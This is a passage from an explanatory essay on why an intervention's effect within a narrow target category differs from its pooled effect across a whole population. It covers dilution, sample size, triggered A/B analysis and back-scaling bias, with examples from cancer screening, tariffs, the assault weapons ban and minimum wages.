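# Aggregate and category-level measures of interventions aimed at a narrow category

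## Two questions about one intervention: the effect in the category and the effect overall

Many interventions target a small part of a large whole. Bowel cancer screening targets one cause of death, a minimum wage targets the lowest-paid jobs, and some further training of language models targets a single class of harmful request. Researchers can judge whether such an intervention worked by looking at the targeted part, such as deaths from bowel cancer or jobs near the minimum wage, or at an average over the whole, such as deaths from all causes or total employment. The two measures can seem to contradict each other. A screening programme may cut deaths from its cancer by a fifth while the overall death rate hardly changes, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about screening from the same trials.

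The *target category* is the group, cause, product or type of request that the intervention is meant to change. The *remainder* is everything else in the pooled population. The *category share*, written s, is the fraction of all units (people, jobs, prompts, messages) that belong to the target category. The *event share*, written e, is the fraction of all counted events (deaths, crimes, failures) that occur in the target category. The *category effect*, written τ, is the change the intervention causes in the outcome rate within the target category. The *pooled effect* is the change it causes in the average outcome over the whole population.

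The word "causes" in both definitions implies a comparison. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the council in which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules, defines a treatment effect as the outcome of treatment compared with what would have happened to the same subjects without it. A fall in deaths after a programme starts is therefore an effect of the programme only if deaths would not have fallen as much without it. The guideline uses the term *estimand* for an exact description of the effect a study sets out to measure, which must specify a population. According to *Review of Recent Pharmacoepidemiologic Post-Market Safety Studies*, that population may be everyone in the trial or a subgroup with a shared characteristic at the start, so a study can properly estimate either effect. *Calibrated Bayesian inference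 for overall and subgroup-specific causal effects* (2026) covers both with one formula, in which an indicator equals 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. Setting it to 1 for everyone turns the subgroup effect into the overall one.

People want the pooled and category-level figures for different reasons. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* argues for the pooled figure because a patient who escapes cancer only to die of something else has not gained much, so patients care about their risk of dying from any cause. *About cancer screenings and saving lives* argues for the category-level figure because a screening test exists to reduce deaths from one cancer, and spreading the gains of a few people over everyone screened makes those gains look trivial. Someone deciding whether to have a colonoscopy may reasonably ask for the pooled figure. A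 health service choosing between two bowel tests needs to know which one prevents more deaths from bowel cancer, and the pooled figure would be of little use for that.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, some bad event happens at a rate of 10% a year among 2% of people and 1% a year among the rest. An intervention halves the rate among the 2% and doesn't change it among the rest.

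| | People | Events without the intervention | Events with it | Rate without | Rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target category | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| Remainder | 98,000 | 980 | 980 | 1% | 1% |
| Whole population | 100,000 | 1,180 | 1,080 | 1.18% | 1.08% |

The intervention prevents 100 events in the target category. This lowers the rate in that category by 5 percentage points, or half its original value, and the rate in the whole population by 0.1 percentage points, or about 8.5% of its original value.

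The absolute pooled effect is the category effect times the category's share of people, or 5 points × 0.02 = 0.1 points. The relative pooled effect depends on the category's share of events. The target category holds 2% of the people but 200 of the 1,180 events, about 17%, because its members have the event at eight and a half times the average rate. Halving the events in the category therefore reduces the total by about 8.5%. A category with very few people can thus matter a good deal to the relative change in the total if events cluster in it. Both calculations assume that the intervention has no effect outside the category.

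When the category is a cause of death, the event share is the natural quantity to use, because nobody can tell beforehand which trial participants will die of, say, bowel cancer. Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, collected 17 trials of cancer screening and calculated what share of deaths in the unscreened groups came from the cancer being screened for. The share was 3.5% in the bowel trials, 4.0% in the prostate trials, 8.2% in the breast trials and 25.6% in the trials of targeted lung screening. If each kind of screening cut deaths from its own cancer by 20%, deaths from all causes would fall by 0.7%, 0.8%, 1.6% and 5.1% respectively. A reader who saw only these totals might think lung screening was seven times as effective as bowel screening, even though each cut deaths from its target cancer by the same proportion.

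### Absolute and relative effects

An absolute effect is the difference between two rates, and a relative effect is that difference divided by the starting rate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, recommends reporting both for any yes-or-no outcome, because neither alone fully describes the effect. The absolute difference depends on how common the event was initially, so it carries over to other populations less well than the relative effect does. A large relative effect on a rare outcome may matter little for public health but a great deal to a person in a high-risk category, such as one of the 2,000 in the example above.

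The choice of format also changes what people decide. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* notes that clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering the risk from 2% to 1%, though both descriptions can fit the same drug. Giving both the relative and the absolute figure guards against this, but only 8% to 20% of trial reports did so in the reviews that *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites.

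With a narrow target, it is easy to confuse a figure's format (relative or absolute) with the population it covers. An advocate can quote the relative effect in the category, 50%, while a sceptic quotes the absolute effect overall, 0.1 points. In a common format, the figures differ only by population, at 50% against 8.5% or 5 points against 0.1 points. It also helps to calculate how many people the intervention must reach to prevent one event. That number is 20 if the intervention can go to the 2,000 people in the category alone. If it has to go to all 100,000 because nobody can identify the 2,000 in advance, the number is 1,000, and cost and side effects in the other 98,000 become the main question.

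### One pooled number, many category effects

An analyst cannot reverse this multiplication using the pooled effect alone. A pooled fall of 0.1 points is consistent with a 5-point fall in 2% of the population and no change elsewhere, or with a 0.1-point fall for everybody. It is also consistent with an intervention that prevents all 200 events in the target category but adds 100 elsewhere. To infer the category effect, the analyst has to make an assumption about the effect on the rest of the population, which they cannot test using the pooled figure.

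*Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata* (2026) shows formally that when researchers evaluate a policy by comparing a place that adopted it with places that did not, the same observed changes and the same population-average effect are compatible with different average effects in the subgroups. More sophisticated modelling does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups, one of 150 people and one of 100, and built a predictor of individual effects that was correct on average over the population but systematically wrong within each group. They show that standard machine-learning estimators can have the same fault even when the training data come from a randomised experiment. Their benchmark for detecting it is a direct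 comparison within the group.

### Every average has weights

An average over the whole population depends on how much weight each item gets, and different weights answer different questions. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, give a fictional trial with three small clusters of 10 participants, where the treatment effect is 5, and three large clusters of 100, where it is 1. (A cluster is a hospital, school or village that enters the trial as a block.) If every participant counts equally, the average effect is 1.4. If every cluster counts equally, it is 3. Both figures are correct and use complete data, but the first describes the average participant and the second the average cluster. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, the consensus guidance for such trials, therefore want the definition of the effect to specify the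 weighting.

The pooled figures in the worked example use unit weights, meaning each person counts once. If an evaluator instead weights each category equally, the result depends on how the categories are divided, even when the events are identical. With two categories, the target and everything else, the average rate falls by 2.5 points. Splitting the remainder into nine categories, for ten in all, reduces the fall to 0.5 points. Splitting it into 49 categories of equal size reduces the fall to 0.1 points, the same as with unit weights.

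Severity weights make worse events count for more. If an event in the target category is ten times as bad as one elsewhere, the weighted total falls from 200 × 10 + 980 = 2,980 to 1,980. That is a fall of about a third, compared with 8.5% in the plain count. When people target a category because its harms are grave, this may be the pooled figure closest to what they care about. However, the choice to count one event as ten of another is a judgement that no trial can supply.

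### Chance

So far the rates have been known exactly, but in practice researchers estimate them from a limited number of cases. They usually run a controlled comparison, in which some units get the intervention, similar ones do not, and the difference in outcomes estimates the effect. If researchers assign the intervention at random, any initial difference between the groups is due to chance rather than to how someone selected them.

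*Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* uses an imaginary trial that randomly assigns 200 people to an intervention or a placebo. Twelve people in the intervention group and 20 in the placebo group fall ill. With 100 people in each group, the risks are 12% and 20%, a difference of 8 percentage points. The *standard error* measures how much this difference would typically vary through chance alone if the trial were repeated at the same size. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n people each, it is the square root of p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n, which is about 5 percentage points here.

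A *95% confidence interval* runs from roughly two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, here from −2 to 18 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that if all the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals built this way over many studies contain the true effect. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

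By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its 95% interval excludes zero. The imaginary trial's result is not significant, but it is far from evidence of no effect, since the interval also includes a benefit of 18 points. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1. Only the second result is significant, even though the two estimates are identical. Likewise, finding a significant change in only the target category or only the remainder does not establish that the intervention affected them differently. To establish that, an analyst has to test the difference between the two effects directly.

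*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if the true effect is of a stated size. If the true risks were 12% and 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group would have a power of about one in three, so it would fail to detect this sizeable benefit about two times out of three. A narrow target lowers power whichever measure the evaluator picks, because the category contains few cases and the effect is diluted in the pooled average.

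### How each measure can mislead

The pooled measure has two weaknesses. It averages the category effect with units that the intervention does not touch, which makes the effect smaller (*dilution*). In the example, a 5-point effect in the category becomes a 0.1-point effect overall. The pooled measure is also affected by unrelated changes in the remainder. If the rate among the other 98,000 people rose from 1% to 1.1% for an unrelated reason, the extra events would cancel almost all of the benefit in a before-and-after comparison.

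Looking only at the target category avoids both problems but introduces two others. The estimate is noisier because it rests on fewer cases, and it depends on each case being categorized correctly. In cancer screening trials, a doctor has to decide which cancer, if any, caused a death, and whether the patient was screened may affect that decision. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* explains that counting deaths from all causes avoids this error, but so few participants die of the target cancer that a trial has very little power to detect a change in the total.

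The category measure cannot detect *displacement*, however large and well labelled the data are. Displacement occurs when the intervention moves harm from the target category into another. If 60 of the 100 events prevented in the example reappeared in the remainder, the category rate would still fall by half, but the net reduction would be only 40 events. This is the main reason to keep a measure that extends beyond the target. Lei and colleagues looked for such harm in the screening trials by counting deaths from everything except the target cancer. These deaths were 0.2% higher in the screened groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% lower to 0.9% higher. Lei and colleagues conclude that screening saves lives. The margin is comfortable for lung and breast cancer. For bowel and prostate cancer, a 20% cut in target deaths lowers total deaths by only 0.7% or 0.8%, so a rise in other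 deaths at the top of that interval would wipe out the gain.

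## How averaging shrinks a narrow effect

A little algebra shows why the pooled effect equals the category effect times the category share whenever the intervention has no effect outside the target category. Let p be the category's outcome rate without the intervention and r the rate in the remainder. The pooled rate, P, is then sp + (1 − s)r. The intervention lowers p by τ, so the pooled rate becomes s(p − τ) + (1 − s)r. Subtracting the new rate from the old one cancels everything to do with the remainder and leaves the *dilution formula*:

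pooled effect = sτ

Dividing by P gives the relative version, (τ/p) × (sp/P), which is the relative reduction within the category times the event share e.

The formula also limits the pooled effect. Even an intervention that prevented every event in the category would lower the pooled rate by only sp, or a fraction e of its starting value.

### The cost in sample size

Suppose a trial has two arms, one with the intervention and one without, and n people in each. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that chance pulls the estimate back below the threshold only one time in five. Putting this into the formula for the standard error and solving for n gives

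n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms and 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, shrinking that difference by a factor of s multiplies the required sample by about 1/s². With a category share of 5%, testing the pooled average takes roughly 400 times as many people as testing the category.

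This assumes that researchers can sample the category directly, for instance from a register of patients with the relevant condition. If they have to find its members in the general population, they must recruit 1/s people for each member. This increases the number of recruits the category test needs but not the number the pooled test needs, so the ratio between the two falls to about 1/s, or 20 in this case.

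If an intervention cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10% in a category that makes up 5% of the population, and the rate for everyone else stays at 20%, the pooled rate falls only to 19.5%. Detecting that pooled change takes about 99,500 people per arm. Detecting the change within the category takes about 196 members per arm, or about 3,900 recruits per arm if researchers have to find them by sampling the whole population. The table repeats the calculation for other category shares.

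| Category share | Pooled rate with the intervention | Category members needed per arm | Recruits per arm to find them | People per arm to test the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 196 | 390 | 900 |
| 20% | 18% | 196 | 980 | 6,000 |
| 5% | 19.5% | 196 | 3,900 | 99,500 |
| 1% | 19.9% | 196 | 19,600 | 2,500,000 |

The pooled test is feasible, if a bit wasteful, when the category covers half the population, but almost no one could run it when the category covers 1%. The exact ratios are somewhat higher than the rules of thumb suggest (about 500 rather than 400 at a 5% share), because outcomes vary less when the failure rate is 10% than when it is close to 20%.

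When events are rare and the question is about relative reductions, the event share e (the fraction of all events that fall in the category) replaces the category share, and the pooled test needs roughly 1/e times as many recruits as the category test. Suppose that detecting a given proportional fall in the category takes D events. The proportional fall in the pooled count is only e times as large, so detecting it takes D/e² events in total. A fraction e of those, or D/e, are in the category. The pooled study therefore has to be large enough to collect D/e category events, while the category study needs only D.

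In the earlier example of 100,000 people, the category held 2% of the people but 17% of the events. Under the 1/s rule, the pooled test would need 50 times as many recruits as the category test, but under the 1/e rule it would need only about 6 times as many. The full formula gives about 175,000 recruits per arm for the pooled test and 21,600 for the category test, a ratio of 8. Bowel cancer causes 3.5% of deaths in screening trials, and a trial needs about 30 times as many participants to detect the fall in total deaths as to detect the fall in bowel cancer deaths.

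### Triggered analysis

Web companies run into dilution all the time, because they test many small features on very large numbers of users. In such a test, often called an A/B test, the company randomly shows each user either the current version of a site or a new one. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe how Microsoft handled the problem in its search engine, Bing. Some features there affect less than 0.1% of traffic. A better weather forecast, for example, matters only when someone searches for the weather. If a feature reached less than 20% of traffic, the team had to supply a *triggered analysis*, which covers only the users whom the change could have affected. It works as follows:

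1. The company randomly assigns users to the new or the current version and records what all of them do.
2. Analysts find the users who triggered the feature. In the treatment group, these are the people who encountered it. In the control group, they are the people who would have encountered it, which the company can establish by logging what the new version would have shown them.
3. Analysts compare the triggered users in the two groups and leave out everyone else. The difference estimates the category effect.
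4. They multiply that difference by the fraction of users who triggered, which converts it into an effect on all users.

The last step applies the dilution formula, so the result estimates the same quantity as a plain comparison of all users, but more precisely. If individual outcomes have variance σ², comparing all n users per group gives an estimate with variance 2σ²/n. The triggered comparison has only sn users per group, so its variance is larger, at 2σ²/(sn). But multiplying an estimate by s multiplies its variance by s², so the converted estimate has variance 2sσ²/n, which is s times that of the plain comparison. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Airbnb, gives the rough heuristic that if 5% of users trigger, the variance falls about twentyfold. This is equivalent to the 1/s rule, since the sample a study needs is proportional to the variance.

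A company that only wants to know whether a feature works can stop at the third step. Deng and Hu give two reasons to go on to the fourth. New features cost money to maintain, so the company needs to know whether the total benefit is worth the expense. Managers also want to compare teams, and a team can much more easily produce a large improvement among a few users than a modest one among all users.

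### Where the usual conversion fails

Multiplying by the triggered share works for *additive metrics*, such as searches per user. A user's total is the sum of what happened in affected and unaffected visits, so the unaffected part cancels. But many standard metrics are ratios. Session success rate per user, for example, is the fraction of each user's visits in which they found what they wanted, averaged over users. Companies like this kind of metric because it counts every user equally, whereas a few very heavy users can dominate a plain total.

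For a ratio metric, analysts who count only the affected visits have to dilute twice: by the fraction of users who triggered, and by the fraction of those users' visits in which they triggered. The usual formula takes the average effect and multiplies it by the average of that second fraction. Deng and Hu show with two users why this goes wrong:

| | Visits | Visits with the feature | Time saved in that visit | Average saving over all the user's visits |
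|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 ms | 50 ms |
| User 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 ms | 2 ms |

The true average saving is (50 + 2)/2 = 26 milliseconds. The usual formula multiplies the average saving in affected visits, 60 milliseconds, by the average fraction of visits affected, (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3, which gives 18 milliseconds. This is too low because the user who gained more per affected visit also met the feature in a larger fraction of visits, and averaging the two quantities separately loses that relationship. The shortfall of 8 milliseconds is the covariance between them. If heavy users gained more but met the feature in a smaller fraction of their visits, the formula would overstate the effect.

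The error can be large. Deng and Hu report cases in which the converted estimate fell outside the 95% confidence interval from the plain comparison of all users. The correct formula multiplies each user's effect by that user's fraction of affected visits, then averages the results. The same caution applies outside web experiments, wherever people are in the target category for part of the time and their response varies with how much time they spend in it.

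The corrected formula is unbiased but can be noisy. Deng and Hu tested it on three Bing experiments with 28 to 40 million users each, keeping all of a user's visits from the first trigger onwards. In the two experiments where a third or more of users triggered, it had a higher variance than the plain difference between all treated and all control users. They therefore propose dropping the conversion and instead adjusting the plain difference, using the same metric calculated on the untriggered data alone. The new feature cannot have affected that data, so any difference between the groups there is due to chance, and some of the same chance difference is present in the overall comparison. Subtracting a suitable multiple of it removes noise without shifting the estimate on average. The new estimate is Δ(X) − θΔ(Y), where Δ(X) is the overall difference, Δ(Y) is the difference in the untriggered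 data, and θ is the multiple that makes the variance smallest. For additive metrics, the ordinary dilution formula amounts to setting θ to 1, which is usually close to the best value but not exactly equal to it.

In the experiment where 5.3% of users triggered, this method cut the variance to 4.4% of its value in the plain comparison. The variance fell to 21% where 33% of users triggered, and to 64% where 65% did. This roughly matches the algebra above, which predicts that the narrowest features benefit most. In the narrowest experiment, analysing only the visits in which the feature appeared, instead of everything a user did after first encountering it, cut the variance further, to 1.75%.

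That extra precision depends on the assumption that the feature doesn't affect later visits. Deng and Hu tested this by looking for a difference in the visits without the feature, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the three experiments. They acknowledge that such a test cannot prove there is no effect. The choice of how much of a single visit to include also matters. If a spelling suggestion helps a user, the success comes from the corrected search that follows, so an analyst who kept only the page showing the suggestion would miss the benefit.

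### The treatment must not change who is in the category

All of this requires that the treatment not affect which users fall into the category. Random assignment makes the full treatment and control groups comparable, but the triggered users in each group are comparable only if the same kinds of people trigger in both.

Suppose 1,000 control users reach a page and 50% of them complete their task. The new version has a more prominent button, which brings in 1,000 similar users plus another 1,000 who are only browsing, 20% of whom would complete a task in either version. The triggered treatment group has 2,000 users and a success rate of 35%. A triggered analysis would show a fall of 15 points, although the new version made nobody less successful. The same problem arises when an economist studies a minimum wage rise by looking at workers who earn low wages *after* it, because the rise affects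 who is in the sample.

The safest categories are those that researchers can define from information recorded before assignment, such as a patient's diagnosis or a worker's wage in the previous year. In web experiments, the equivalent is to define triggering for both groups by what would have happened under the new version. Researchers can check the definition by counting the triggered users in each group. If assignment was 50/50 but triggered users split 55/45 in a large sample, something other than chance is selecting them. Deng and colleagues warn that complicated triggering rules often produce such mismatches, and that the triggered analysis is then untrustworthy.

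Sometimes the analyst can't tell which control users belong to the category. If the trigger is accepting an invitation, and the company invites only the treatment group, nobody knows which control users would have accepted. Deng and colleagues handle this by reweighting the control group to resemble the treated users who declined. The feature affects neither group, so the difference between them should average zero, and the analyst can subtract it as noise, as before. In one real experiment, this reduced the variance by a factor of 60. If the reweighting is poor, though, the difference no longer averages zero and subtracting it introduces a bias, so Deng and colleagues recommend testing for this first.

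### Washing machines and the price index

National statistics rarely include a randomised control group, but averaging dilutes a narrow effect in the same way. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on washing machines from nearly all the countries that supplied them. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020), in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*, estimate that the price of washers rose by nearly 12% and that the price of dryers, which the tariffs did not cover, rose by an equivalent amount. They find that consumer prices rose more than in proportion to the tariff when dryers and price increases by domestic brands are included.

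The consumer price index weights each product by its share of household spending. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2018) release for June of that year, all major appliances together have a weight of 0.079%, and laundry equipment is part of that. A 12% rise in laundry equipment prices could have added at most 0.0095 percentage points to the overall index, and the Bureau publishes changes in the index to the nearest 0.1 points. Energy prices also rose by 12% over the year to June 2018, but energy has a weight of about 8%, so the rise contributed nearly a full percentage point to overall inflation of 2.9%.

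Sampling error alone would hide the effect on washers in the overall index. The standard error of a one-month change in that index is 0.03 points. The sharpest monthly rise in laundry equipment prices, 9.6% in April, could have moved the index by at most 0.008 points, about a quarter of a standard error. The change is obvious in the category's own series, where prices rose 13.1% over the year. Baker (2018), writing on the day the June figures came out, judged that the tariffs were almost certainly a factor and noted that the category makes up less than 0.1% of the index.

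Someone setting interest rates could rely on the overall index and safely ignore these tariffs. But it would be a mistake to infer from that index that the tariffs did not raise the price of washing machines. The choice of category also matters. An economist who compared washers with dryers, assuming the tariffs had not affected dryer prices, would have found almost no effect because both prices rose together.

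### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 the United States began a ten-year ban on the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semiautomatic guns with military-style features, known as assault weapons. The law also banned most magazines that hold more than ten rounds. It exempted guns and magazines made before it took effect. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study for the National Institute of Justice, found that criminals had used assault weapons in about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, and in no more than 8% by any estimate. After the ban, the share of gun crimes involving these weapons fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities studied.

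These are changes over time in a share, so they indicate the category effect only roughly, but they show how little total gun crime could have moved. A fall of 17% to 72% amounts to 0.3% to 1.4% of all gun crime if the starting share was 2%, and 1.4% to 5.8% if it was 8%. Gun crime fell steeply across the country in the 1990s for many reasons, so a change of about 1% would be very hard to detect. It would not necessarily be trivial, since there were over 340,000 assaults and robberies with guns in 2000, and 1% of that is about 3,400 crimes.

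Even those percentages assume that the missing crimes never happened. More likely, many offenders used a different gun. Koper and colleagues see no clear reason to expect the ban to reduce the number of armed assaults and robberies. They would expect fewer shots per attack, and therefore fewer people hit and fewer wounds per victim. If so, total gun crime is the wrong outcome to measure, even with a large sample. The ban could affect the number of gunshot victims more directly, but dilution is severe there too. In one city, offenders fired more than ten shots in only 3% of handgun attacks involving gunfire, and those attacks produced almost 5% of the gunshot victims.

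An overall effect can also be small because a law has changed little within the category it targets, as happened at first with large magazines. These were much more common in crime than assault weapons, and 14% to 26% of guns used in crime had them before the ban. But in the four places where Koper and colleagues had data, the use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s. Americans already owned about 25 million exempt magazines, and importers brought in another 4.7 million between 1995 and 2000. Researchers could not have told from a national total whether a provision had reduced the use of a rare weapon or had so far failed to reduce the use of a common magazine.

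Koper and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent drop in gun violence, that a definitive assessment was premature, and that the effects of renewing the ban might be "too small for reliable measurement". The Washington Times (2004) opened its article on the study with the stronger claim that the ban "is not responsible" for the decline, though it also quoted the more cautious wording. The ban expired in September 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, opponents pointed out that criminals used such weapons in a small fraction of violent crimes both before and after the ban. This is a fair argument that the law could not have done much about violent crime as a whole, but it does not settle whether the law reduced the use of the weapons it covered.

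### Why "no detectable pooled effect" is not "no effect"

In the earlier example, a category with a 5% share has its failure rate fall from 20% to 10%. If a study has 10,000 people in each arm, the pooled difference is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.56 points, which gives the study about a 14% chance of finding a significant pooled effect. Among the roughly 500 category members in each arm, the difference is 10 points with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the chance of a significant result is over 99%.

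The null result also does not rule out a larger effect. If the pooled estimate were exactly zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 1.1 points. Eliminating every failure in the category would lower the pooled rate by only 1 point, which is within that interval, so the estimate would be compatible with an intervention that prevented all of them.

Researchers can check for this before they collect data by comparing the ceiling on the pooled effect (sp, or e in relative terms) with the standard error they expect. If the ceiling is less than about 2.8 standard errors, the study will often miss even a complete success, and a null result provides very little evidence about the category. With 99,500 people per arm, however, a pooled estimate of zero would have an interval of about 0.35 points on either side, which excludes the 0.5-point fall. This would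 be evidence against a halving of the category's failure rate, provided that nothing in the remainder offset the benefit.

Koper and colleagues are similarly cautious about studies of earlier state bans on assault weapons, a few of which suggest that the bans did not reduce crime. Some of these studies did not look at gun homicides and shootings, the outcomes the bans were most likely to affect. Most of the state bans had been in force for two years or less when the federal law took effect, and weapons could still come in from other states. It is hard to tell from such studies whether the bans had no effect or had one that the researchers were unlikely to detect.

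## When something else changes: errors that grow as the category shrinks

The dilution formula assumes that the outcome outside the target category stays the same. If it does, a researcher with only pooled data can recover the category effect by *back-scaling*, or dividing the pooled change by the category's share. For example, if the pooled failure rate falls by 0.5 points and the intervention could have affected only 5% of people, the rate among those people must have fallen by 10 points.

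Suppose, though, that the rate in the remainder also falls, by an amount δ, for reasons unrelated to the intervention. (If the rate rises, δ is negative.) The pooled rate then falls by sτ + (1 − s)δ, and dividing this by s gives

back-scaled estimate = τ + ((1 − s)/s)δ

The multiplier (1 − s)/s is the number of people in the remainder for every person in the category, which is 19 at a share of 5% and 99 at a share of 1%. Back-scaling attributes any change among those 19 or 99 people to the one person in the category. The table shows the result when the true category effect is a fall of 10 points and the rate in the remainder moves by 0.1 points.

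| Category share | Size of the bias | Estimate if the remainder's rate falls by 0.1 points | Estimate if it rises by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 points | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 5% | 1.9 points | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 9.9 points | 19.9 | 0.1 |

When the category's share is 1%, an unrelated change of 0.1 points can double the apparent effect or erase it. If the remainder's rate fell by 0.2 points, the estimate would be 29.8 points, which is impossible in a category that started at 20%. A researcher would notice that error, but could mistake an estimate of 19.9 points for a near-total success.

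Back-scaling also divides the standard error by s. In the earlier study with 10,000 people in each arm and a 5% share, the pooled difference had a standard error of 0.56 points, so the back-scaled estimate has a standard error of 11.2 points. Measuring the category directly in the same study gives a standard error of 2.2 points. More data would reduce the standard error but not the bias. With four million people before the intervention and four million after, if the remainder fell by 0.1 points, the 95% interval would run from about 10.8 to 13.0 points and exclude the true value of 10.

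In a randomised trial, the same outside events affect both arms, so δ is zero on average and only the noise remains. The bias affects before-and-after comparisons and comparisons between places that chose a policy and places that did not.

### When the mix of categories changes

A pooled rate can also change because the categories grow or shrink. For example, a hospital might introduce a new procedure while its share of high-risk patients happens to double.

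| | Share of patients before | Share after | Complication rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Low-risk | 95% | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 3.42% |

The complication rate fell by a tenth in both categories, yet the overall rate rose by 0.52 percentage points. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every category reverses in the pooled data. If the procedure had made no difference in either category, the overall rate would have risen more, to 3.8%.

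An analyst can split the pooled change into two parts. The *within-category* part is each category's change in rate times its average share over the two periods, summed across categories. Here that is −2 × 0.075 for high-risk patients plus −0.2 × 0.925 for low-risk patients, or −0.335 points. The *mix* part is each category's change in share times its average rate, also summed across categories. Here that is 0.05 × 19 for high-risk patients plus −0.05 × 1.9 for low-risk patients, or +0.855 points. Together they equal the observed rise of 0.52 points.

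*Standardisation* removes the mix part by applying the rates from both periods to one fixed set of shares. With the original shares of 5% and 95%, the overall rate falls from 2.9% to 2.61%. With the later shares of 10% and 90%, it falls from 3.8% to 3.42%. The relative reduction is 10% either way because both categories improved by the same proportion, but the absolute reduction depends on the mix the analyst chooses. When categories move in opposite directions, the choice of mix can even determine whether the standardised rate rises or falls. If the high-risk rate fell by 2 points and the low-risk rate rose by 0.15, the standardised rate would rise by 0.04 points with the original mix and fall by 0.065 with the later one. An analyst should therefore choose the mix before seeing the results, and report the category rates as well.

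Some changes in patient mix produce the same error however small the category is. If a category with a 20% rate grows from 5% to 6% of patients while everyone else stays at 2%, the pooled rate rises by 0.18 points, which back-scaling turns into an error of 3.6 points. If the category grows by the same proportion from 1% to 1.2%, the error is again 3.6 points. But a change in the mix *within* the remainder, such as an increase in the average age of the low-risk patients, acts like δ, so its effect is multiplied by 19 when the category is 5% of patients and by 99 when it is 1%.

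If high-risk patients came to the hospital because of the new procedure, the change in patient mix is one of the procedure's effects, and standardisation removes it. The standardised rate still shows whether similar patients did better, but a manager planning for the number of complications needs the unadjusted figure.

### Counting jobs by wage

A rise in the minimum wage directly affects few jobs, while total employment changes for many other reasons. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) studied 138 increases in US state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. It included only increases of at least 25 cents an hour that directly affected at least 2% of workers. On average, the minimum rose by 10.1% after inflation, and 8.6% of workers had earned less than the new minimum in the year before the increase.

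The study uses a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, but not of a shock that hit only the adopting places.

Cengiz and colleagues used hourly wages from a government survey sample of 4.7 million workers to sort jobs into bins 25 cents wide. For each state and quarter, they counted the jobs in each bin per head of population and scaled the counts to match employers' records, which cover nearly all jobs but don't include hourly wages. They estimated how the number of jobs at each distance from the new minimum wage changed from three years before the increase to five years after.

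A minimum wage increase should reduce the number of jobs that pay less than the new minimum. Cengiz and colleagues call the jobs that disappear from this range *missing jobs*. If employers keep these workers and raise their pay, the jobs reappear at or just above the new minimum as *excess jobs*. If employers cut the jobs instead, there will be fewer excess jobs than missing ones. The researchers counted missing jobs down to $4 below the new minimum and excess jobs up to $5 above it, because some employers also raise the pay of workers who earn slightly more than the minimum.

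Missing jobs amounted to 1.8% of total employment before the increase (standard error 0.4%), and excess jobs to 2.1% (0.3%). Dividing the net change by the 8.6% of workers who had earned less than the new minimum gives a 2.8% rise in their employment (standard error 2.9%). This rise is not statistically significant, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 3% of affected jobs to a gain of about 8.5%. The affected workers' average wage rose by 6.8% (1.0%).

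That division by 8.6% is a form of back-scaling, but it starts from a count that leaves out most of the economy. At this share the multiplier is about 10.6, so if the researchers had started from total employment, an unrelated 0.3% fall in all other jobs would have looked like a 3.2% loss of the affected jobs, which is more than the standard error of their estimate.

The increases studied set the minimum wage at 37% to 59% of the median wage, and employment effects were no worse at the top of that range. The main exception was industries that compete with producers elsewhere, particularly manufacturing. In these industries, a 10% rise in affected workers' wages was associated with a fall of about 14% in their employment, although this estimate is imprecise.

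### Job losses far above the minimum

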